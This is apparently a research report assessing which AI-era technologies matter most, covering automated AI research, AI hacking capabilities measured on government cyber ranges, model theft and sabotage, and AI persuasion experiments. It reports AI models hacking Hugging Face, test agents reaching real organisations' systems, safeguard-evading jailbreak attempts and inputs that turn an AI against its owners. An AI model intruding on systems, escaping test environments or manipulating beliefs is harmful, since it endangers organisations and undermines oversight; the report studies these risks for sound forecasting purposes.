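People often confuse impressive technologies with influential ones. The error shows when the case for a technology consists of a record, a prize or a demonstration, and nobody can say whose decisions or capabilities it would change. Victor Seow, another reviewer in Drezner and colleagues, recalls a story by Nikolai Leskov in which Russian smiths, with astonishing skill, fit tiny horseshoes to a mechanical flea from England and leave it unable to dance.

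Another mistake is to count linked technologies twice. If a new battery makes possible a new drone that would have an effect of 10, a list that gives 10 to the drone and 10 to the battery counts the same effect twice. Estimating the effect of each technology without the other, and then of both together, exposes the error. Most tools built on language models need this check because they share the same underlying progress.

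People who ignore deployment date a technology's arrival from its first working prototype. The United States had a working atomic bomb in July 1945, but three years later it could still prepare only two a day. Computers were common for years before their effects showed up in productivity statistics, a delay the economist Robert Solow complained about in 1987.

People can also easily confuse how much a technology matters with how much anyone can do about it. A funder makes this mistake by ranking technologies by their effects and handing out money in that order. Suppose one technology has an effect of 10, but the funder can raise its chance of arriving in time by only 0.1 percentage points. Another has an effect of 2, and the funder can raise its chance by 5 points with the same money. The expected benefit is 0.01 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so funding the second achieves ten times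 as much.

Forethought expects this kind of leverage to be greater for earlier changes, because they are easier to predict and only people alive before they happen can prepare for them. Work done now on later problems may also matter little once AI can do huge amounts of the same work. But some later changes need preparation to start now, which is partly why Forethought doesn't conclude that people should always choose the earliest change.

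## Automated research

Automated research is research in which AI systems do most of the work, from proposing an idea to testing it. It comes first among the candidates because the others depend on it. In the timing formula, it sets *k*, the speed-up AI gives to part of the work, so it changes when nearly everything else arrives. It also has more influence than any other candidate on which of the four worlds people end up in.

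Automated research can cause an intelligence explosion only if it improves AI itself. Advances in other sciences, such as a better battery, do very little to improve the AI that made them. AI research also needs little besides computers and the staff of a few companies, while most other research depends on slower work in laboratories and factories.

### A century in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, March 2025) argues that automated research would probably bring a century of technological progress within ten years, because AI research effort could grow much faster than human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. The number of copies that can be run therefore grows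 about 25-fold a year, before counting any improvement in what each copy can do.

Such growth changes little while AI does only a small share of the world's research. Once AI systems collectively do about as much research as all human researchers, a point called parity, total research effort grows roughly as fast as AI's. Forethought thinks parity is likely within two decades and could come well within one.

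Progress still doesn't rise in proportion to effort, because each discovery tends to make the next one harder and researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Allowing for both, Forethought calculates that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year. In its conservative scenario, AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement and training runs stop growing, but algorithms get 2.5 times more efficient each year and the computing power for running them doubles. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, which in the model is enough for more than 300 years of progress.

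With that much margin, the exact growth rates hardly matter, but reaching parity with human researchers matters a great deal because the ten-year period starts only then. An AI that does 90% of a researcher's job superbly but cannot do the rest may leave people as the limiting factor for years.

### What could slow it down

Physical experiments are the most obvious obstacle. A clinical trial that follows patients for two years takes two years, no matter how well it is designed. Forethought argues that AI could put enormous effort into choosing the best experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. To allow for the remaining delays, it raises the required increase in effort from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, still far below ten-million-fold. That allowance is a guess, and it assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing experiments, which may not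 be true in some fields.

Forethought also replies that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. This may be right, but it is not much help in choosing between technologies, because a funder who wants a vaccine cannot use progress in mathematics instead.

AI research also depends on experiments, which run on computer chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, while final training runs took only 10%. If a company gets ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips, many of them will have to wait to run experiments. Nobody knows how far extra researchers can substitute for chips, and the one attempt to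 measure this that the paper cites was inconclusive. Some better algorithms also help only in larger training runs, so a shortage of chips could hold back even a company with excellent ideas.

Institutions slow AI research less than other sciences, because a company needs few permits to let one model improve another. But the company does need data centres, and local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*. Companies can also pause their own work. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after discovering that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

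### When the loop sustains itself

AI that can do AI research might not cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues examine when progress would keep accelerating even if a company's human staff and chips stayed fixed. They show that if each improvement is sufficiently harder to find than the last, even fully automated research will slow down.

In their simplest calibration, acceleration sustains itself if

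*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is the percentage growth in the efficiency of algorithms for each 1% growth in research effort, *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point of capability, and *c* converts efficiency back into capability. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which *c* is about 6.5, so a tripling of efficiency adds about seven points. They set *r* at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The condition then requires *e* to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each new point on the index would have to increase research effort by at least 15%.

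Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 whose effect on engineers' productivity was unclear. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point. The gain would have had to be more than ninefold to reach the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

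The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends heavily on which estimates are used. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, rather than three. That makes *r* about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to roughly 7%, below the estimate of 9%, so the loop is strong enough. But if the true productivity gain was only twofold, the estimate falls to about 4% and the loop is too weak again. They expect *e* to be rising in any case.

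Forethought was less pessimistic in 2025. It interpreted studies of software as showing that doubling research effort generally more than doubles performance, and it gave roughly even odds that AI-driven research would accelerate on its own.

A loop could also be strong but narrow. Most of the tests that AI companies use have clear goals and checkable answers, and AI might become much better at raising scores on them without becoming much better at anything else. AI might also improve only part of the process. Suppose that training a model has two steps, each using half the computing power, and AI finds a way to do one of them with almost none. Training becomes twice as efficient, and then the gains stop until somebody improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and someone observing it midway could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

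### What the companies report

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research is automated. The index uses a scale that runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5), developed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Claude "leads" a piece of work (AL4) if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude at least collaborated closely on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it with full autonomy.

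Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. The trend is too steep to result from this method alone, but the index measures who does the work, not how fast research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 35% faster. People can also become the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June.

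OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The announcement relied on OpenAI's own measurements. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that between March and October the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Since agents still failed to complete most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, they can do work that takes days only if people step in often.

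The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas*, 2026). If researchers learn what agents do well and delegate more of it, the success rate will rise even if the agents don't improve.

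OpenAI also asked its researchers where their main ideas had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the team responsible for the first stage of training said that people had come up with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, members of the same team said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said that his idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These are a few people's recollections, but they concern coming up with ideas, which has been the part of research hardest for AI to do.

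None of these figures directly measures whether AI as a whole is improving faster. In September Anthropic reported that it had not found a sustained doubling of its pace. Two months later, METR's assessment nearly contradicted this. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company and estimated that its models' scores on an internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, about 29 points a year instead of 15. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but stressed that this guess was very uncertain.

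The estimate of 1.9 has such a wide interval that it does not strictly refute Anthropic's finding. It is still the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, because outsiders with access to internal data produced it. The estimate is also compatible with a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself, because Anthropic's staff and chips were growing, and while they grow even a weak loop speeds up progress.

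### What independent tests found

Outside researchers have tested whether agents can carry out a whole research project, and the results are much less impressive. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had one question, six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and additional money for computing. The answers had not been published, so the agents could not look them up. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

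They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves, which surprised most of the collaborators who had made predictions beforehand. But they tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and wrote up the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers identified many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

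Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, so the fault was probably not specific to Claude. Better models have come out since. The biggest doubt, which Kirgis and colleagues raise themselves, is how much of the progress at leading companies requires this kind of open-ended research. If most of it comes from raising well-defined scores, agents could fail at writing papers and still drive an intelligence explosion.

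A test by Epoch AI addresses part of that doubt. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to find a new training method as good as one people had recently invented, which the models had never seen. The goal was measurable, and the agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains. This result covers only one method in an early version of the test, but it suggests that a clear score is not enough for agents to succeed when the task requires a new idea.

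The Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, which ended on 12 November. Over 12 weeks, nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with papers by people, without knowing which were which. They rated the agents' work higher for experimental rigour (9.02 against 7.00 out of 10) and slightly lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45). AI judges may well favour the way AI writes, so the score for rigour deserves little weight. The lower score for novelty is more informative, because any such bias would have raised it.

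### Mathematics before the laboratory

Mathematics has changed more than any other field outside AI itself. The best AI score on Tier 4, the hardest problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, was about 5% when Epoch released the tier in July 2025. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of the whole benchmark. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores come from different sets of problems, but the corrections cannot explain most of the increase.

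On 6 October OpenAI went beyond benchmark problems, whose answers are already known, and published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI acknowledged that results without such proofs could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and decide whether the result is interesting, so the 722 manuscripts can't be counted as accepted discoveries.

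More results followed in November. AIAIAI.FYI's *Research*, a page of news summaries, reports that the mathematician Gil Kalai described new OpenAI papers that settle several well-known problems, including the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the geometry behind a standard method of optimisation. It also reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, called the big companies' AI proofs "toxic waste" because they provide so little understanding. The proofs may still be correct, but his complaint suggests that human mathematicians will absorb the results more slowly than AI produces them.

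Biology has no equivalent of these results so far. Anthropic said on 23 September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Claude may still have contributed something useful, but we can't tell from this case how much AI speeds up biology, because it is unclear how much was left for Claude to discover.

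Mathematics speeds up first mainly because computers can check proofs quickly. An AI can attempt a proof, have a computer find the mistake and try again thousands of times in a day, and developers can use the same checks to train the next model. A biologist who wants to know whether an enzyme works has to make it and measure what it does. In terms of the timing formula, AI can speed up almost all of mathematical research but a smaller share of biological research, and no one has to build a factory to produce a proof.

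Laboratory science can move quickly where the measurements already exist. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from experimentally determined protein structures, then predicted more than 200 million others. So after mathematics and software, the next fields to advance quickly will probably be those with large stores of good data or reliable simulations. Medicine has some such data and simulations, but its trials remain slow.

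### What it means in each world

In the sudden world, automated AI research is decisive because it sets off the intelligence explosion before much else has changed. Some current evidence fits this pattern. AI research at Anthropic may be going almost twice as fast, while in a survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

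In the broad-acceleration world, automated research speeds up nearly every other technology, starting with those that are mostly software, followed by those that need factories or clinical trials. The weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues found would matter less there, as long as people chose the questions and agents did the engineering. The reasoning-tools-first world requires automated research to lag behind other uses of AI. That may be hard to arrange, since an AI whose judgement is good enough to advise a government might also have the judgement that AI researchers still find lacking in agents.

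The long-delay world limits automated AI research by definition, either because the loop of AI improving AI is too weak or because governments restrict it. AI could still speed up other sciences, because existing systems would get cheaper to run. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. If a treaty stopped improvements in algorithms as well, hardware alone, at 1.5-fold a year, would bring the cost down only to about $88 million. A ban on making AI more efficient would therefore also delay medicines and materials that cheaper AI could help develop.

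The best single measurement for telling these worlds apart would be how much research productivity rises with each additional point of capability. A company could estimate this by giving randomly chosen teams a newer or an older model and comparing their results. It could more easily ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both, although METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that staff are poor at answering similar questions. Companies would also need to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. There are no public figures for spending on running agents.

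The sudden world becomes more likely if the productivity gain per point rises past the threshold while agents keep failing at open-ended research and firms elsewhere notice little. Gains that also appear in fields where results are hard to check would favour broad acceleration. The best sign of a long delay for technical reasons would be a gain per point that falls or stays flat for several model generations. The measurements also have to arrive while they are still useful. At the rate METR estimated, Anthropic's models would have gained about six points on the company's index during the 11-week assessment.

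## Cyber capabilities

A computer can check much of the work in software security, which is also what let mathematics speed up early. For example, it can check whether an attempt to break into a test machine succeeded. Cyber capabilities and automated research are the candidate technologies that have most clearly arrived. Models already do security work, a government institute measures how well they do it, and attackers have begun to use them.

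A flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. Finding one can take skilled people weeks, and most code never gets that much attention. Exploiting a flaw means turning it into a reliable way in, which few people can do against a well-protected system. Repairing it means writing a fix, or patch, checking that the patch breaks nothing else, and installing it on every affected machine. AI reduces the work in every step except installation, which may have to wait until a hospital or power station can shut its systems down. The deployment delay *D* in the timing formula is close to zero for an attacker and can be years for the owner of old equipment.

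### What the British tests measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks called ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

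By May, a newer version of the same model was finishing in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a range that no model had solved before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone tracking only new model releases would have missed this improvement.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete at least 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI's test can no longer settle this, because only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

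The ranges used in April and May left out much of what stops real attackers. The models started with access to the network, nobody defended it, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. So AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with strong access controls, automated protection and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to build, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

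On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two models succeeded in all 23 of their completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the test network's built-in protections, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

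The lack of human defenders is probably the most important gap. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws but no better at evading detection (52% against 51%). A company with a competent security team may therefore be much safer than the Zero Energy result suggests, but many companies have no such team. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

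### OpenAI's Critical threshold

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases the rating on benchmarks and on expert-led tests in which Astra defeated the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but some of them might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

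Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two evaluations used different targets, and "hardened" has no agreed meaning, so the results may not conflict. AISI's later results support the Critical rating, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). Outside support is useful because OpenAI itself defines the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough for release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate monitoring is supposed to catch the rest.

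The danger comes from AI agents themselves as well as from people who misuse them. In several incidents in 2026, agents being tested reached the systems of real organisations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that one of these incidents happened during AISI's own testing.

### Stealing a rival's AI

A trained model is a set of numbers in computer files. A thief who copies those files gets the result of an enormous training effort for almost nothing, although the owner still has the model and loses only exclusive access to it.

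Bostrom's example of two projects six months apart illustrates how much stealing a model could matter. If the rival steals the leader's AI on the day that AI can do most of the research, the rival skips six months of work and can enter the period of rapid growth at the same time as the leader. It would still need enough chips to run the stolen model. That model also loses value as the leader's AI improves, so stealing the training methods may be more useful in the long run. The AI Futures Project thinks China could probably steal them.

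The target in Zero Energy was the research network of a company doing sensitive commercial work, similar to the network a model thief would want to reach. The leading AI companies presumably guard their networks better. According to OpenAI's safety overview for Astra, the company has introduced stricter isolation and encrypts saved copies of its models. Employees could still take bribes, which better software does not prevent.

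Theft of the leading company's model makes a decisive strategic advantage less likely, which is good if the company would have abused one. But it also leaves a careful company less time to spend on safety. A company with a six-month lead could pause for three months and still be ahead, but it would probably believe it couldn't pause if its model had been stolen the week before.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

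A government that cannot catch up may try to slow the leader down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state would see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to its survival and would sabotage the project. The state might start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, move on to physical attacks on data centres. If every state expects this, none gains much by racing for dominance. The paper calls this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

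Critics, including analysts at the research organisation RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate for an attack that everybody can see, whereas a saboteur has to act beforehand, based on a guess about how far the rival has got. Even METR, which had Anthropic's cooperation, could not estimate the company's speed-up precisely, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less information.

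Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, probably wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. If sabotage disrupted a training run, an AI company could restart from the latest saved copy of the model. Missiles would do more lasting damage to a data centre, but firing them at a nuclear power could start a war.

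Supporters of deterrence through sabotage can reply that a saboteur doesn't need certainty, since a delay of a few weeks could decide a close race. But if weeks matter that much, each side has reason to strike early and hide its progress, which makes deterrence less stable. The threat may also weaken just when it is needed, because the state closest to superintelligence will probably have the best AI for protecting its data centres. Cyber sabotage is therefore more plausible as a way to delay a rival than as a way to keep a lasting peace.

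### Disrupting infrastructure

Attacks on public services and power grids affect far more people than the theft of a model, but they are less likely to change who ends up in control. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AI-assisted attacks have recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days.

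The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states. It counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026 (ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*).

A week-long outage usually fails the test's third question, because its effects mostly end when service returns. It would matter more during a military crisis, or if a government gave in to the threat of an outage. A cyberattack that completely disarmed an opponent would be what RAND calls a "wonder weapon". Such an attack belongs under military technology, as do attacks on nuclear command.

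### Does defence win in the long run?

Optimists argue that defenders have a lasting advantage because they can scan their code before releasing it, and attackers have nothing left to exploit once every flaw is fixed. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) makes a more careful version of the argument, in which better tools help attackers at first and defenders later.

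A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose that a program has ten flaws, and that attackers and defenders each have the same probability *p* of finding any one of them. Attackers get in if they find at least one flaw that the defenders missed, which has probability

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰

If a program has ten security flaws, and attackers and defenders each have an independent probability *p* of finding any given flaw, the chance that attackers find at least one flaw that defenders miss is 61% when *p* is 10%, 94% when *p* is 50%, and about 9% when *p* is 99%. So in this model, better tools favor defenders once the tools are good enough, as optimists expect. But the model assumes that defenders install every fix. If each fix has only an even chance of reaching a given machine, then at *p* = 99% attackers get into that machine 99.9% of the time.

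AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's Project Glasswing let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to search for flaws in important software before any wider release. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, and planned to follow this with a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. These programmes are good evidence that defenders can find flaws early, but the number of machines that receive the fixes matters more.

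NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* tells organisations to expect a flood of patches for problems that have built up over decades, and Haigh now advises them to patch within hours. But many energy companies run equipment that was never meant to be connected to the internet, and some of it is difficult to patch. Scanning code also doesn't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing impostor. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four routes, which include this kind of phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

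Defenders also have limited time to prepare, because anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the leading open models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, an open model will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps, though Haigh, quoted by Help Net Security, expects open models to reach Astra-level abilities during 2027.

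Defenders will probably gain the advantage first in software that updates automatically and has a well-funded maker. A web browser can easily be updated within four months, but replacing a power station's control system takes far longer. In old infrastructure, defenders may not gain the advantage until after superintelligence arrives.

Encryption is especially slow to replace, and quantum computers may make much of it obsolete. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that a machine with fewer than a million qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, could break a common form of encryption in under a week, down from his 2019 estimate of 20 million qubits. Nobody has built a machine close to that size, but spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later. The United States began publishing standards for quantum-resistant encryption in 2024, and Google recommends completing the switch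 by 2029 (Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). AI may weaken encryption before such a machine exists. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency called for the switch to speed up immediately, because AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in encryption now in use. American agencies said the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). Anthropic has also published an attack on two of the newer standards, but it would take far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical.

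### How much it matters in each world

A short private lead matters most in the sudden world. At the February doubling time, a developer with a lead of 4 to 7 months can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those its rivals can complete. If superintelligence is less than a year away, that lead could last for most of the remaining race. The leader could use it to spy on rival projects, delay them and protect its own, and the rivals would have little time to respond. These gains could outlast the cyber tools because they would affect who builds superintelligence.

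In the broad-acceleration world, each lead runs out and a new one replaces it. Most of the harm then falls on those who patch slowly, such as small firms, hospitals and poorer countries. Governments could do a lot of good by paying to replace old systems, and AI companies could do the same by giving defenders access before everyone else.

If reasoning tools come first and a government relies on an AI adviser, an intruder who can alter the adviser's answers may have more influence than one who steals files. A wide access gap would make this particularly dangerous, because the victims might not have the tools to notice the tampering.

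A long delay gives defenders time to replace old equipment and encryption, so they have a real chance of gaining their long-run advantage. But if the delay comes from a treaty, maintaining it also requires guarding the strongest existing models for a decade or more. A thief with enough chips could restart the race from a stolen copy, and a software patch could not undo the theft.

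## Persuasion tools

A company can measure how persuasive a chatbot is by asking people what they think before and after they talk to it, although no computer can check an argument's effect on a listener the way it checks a proof or an attempted break-in. The company can then train the chatbot on the conversations that changed people's minds the most, so tools for changing what people believe or do improve along with language models. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots that could persuade them. These tools pass the timing question in all four worlds. It is much less clear how large their effects are outside a laboratory, and who would gain from them.

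### Kokotajlo's forecast

In *Persuasion Tools*, written two years before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo (2020) speculated about the forms persuasion technology might take. An analyser would work out which messages succeed with which people, as campaigns already do with focus groups. A feeder would choose what people see, as search engines and social media feeds do. A chatbot would talk to its target directly, while a coach would read the conversation and tell a human persuader what to say next. He also listed drugs that make people more suggestible, and inputs that make an AI system switch sides, which an attacker could find by experimenting on a stolen copy.

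He thought most of these could come before AGI because persuasion doesn't require an AI that can do everything else, and weak versions already existed. Software could also learn from millions of conversations with similar people, while past propagandists had to learn from slow and noisy feedback.

Kokotajlo predicted that persuasion tools would improve gradually, that defences would improve too, and that the result would be a modest decline in how well society reasons, not mass delusion. This still worried him because the decline would come just as people needed to notice and solve the problems of advanced AI. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools were a more important problem than AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

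Kokotajlo speculated mainly about ideologies. Believers would use the tools on outsiders and also on themselves, to strengthen their existing faith. Because some movements would have better tools than others, he expected fewer and more powerful ideologies. A commenter replied that their number might stay the same while each became harder to leave, and Kokotajlo conceded that he had perhaps been wrong to emphasise the number. Entrenchment alone could cause much of the damage, since rival camps would share fewer trusted sources and find it harder to coordinate. Another commenter noted that entrenchment might also be permanent, because people who have adopted new values see no reason to go back.

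### AI against debaters and canvassers

Six years later, there is good evidence on how persuasive a chatbot can be when somebody pays attention to it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten policy positions. The participants then exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, without knowing whether it was an AI or a human, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

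| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, been paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but their results did not improve significantly.

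Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI's lead may therefore be smaller in speech, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second. (The platform also blocked copying and pasting, so the humans could not use prepared answers as a real campaign would.)

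In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is rough because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's effect was clearly larger.

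These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on giving after about four and a half months.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*) compared the possible causes in a larger set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added an estimated 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size but with different later training were 3.5 points apart.

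Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 points to the persuasive effect on average. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it more persuasive than telling it to use stories or appeal to moral values. One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36 to 42% of the conversation's persuasive effect remained.

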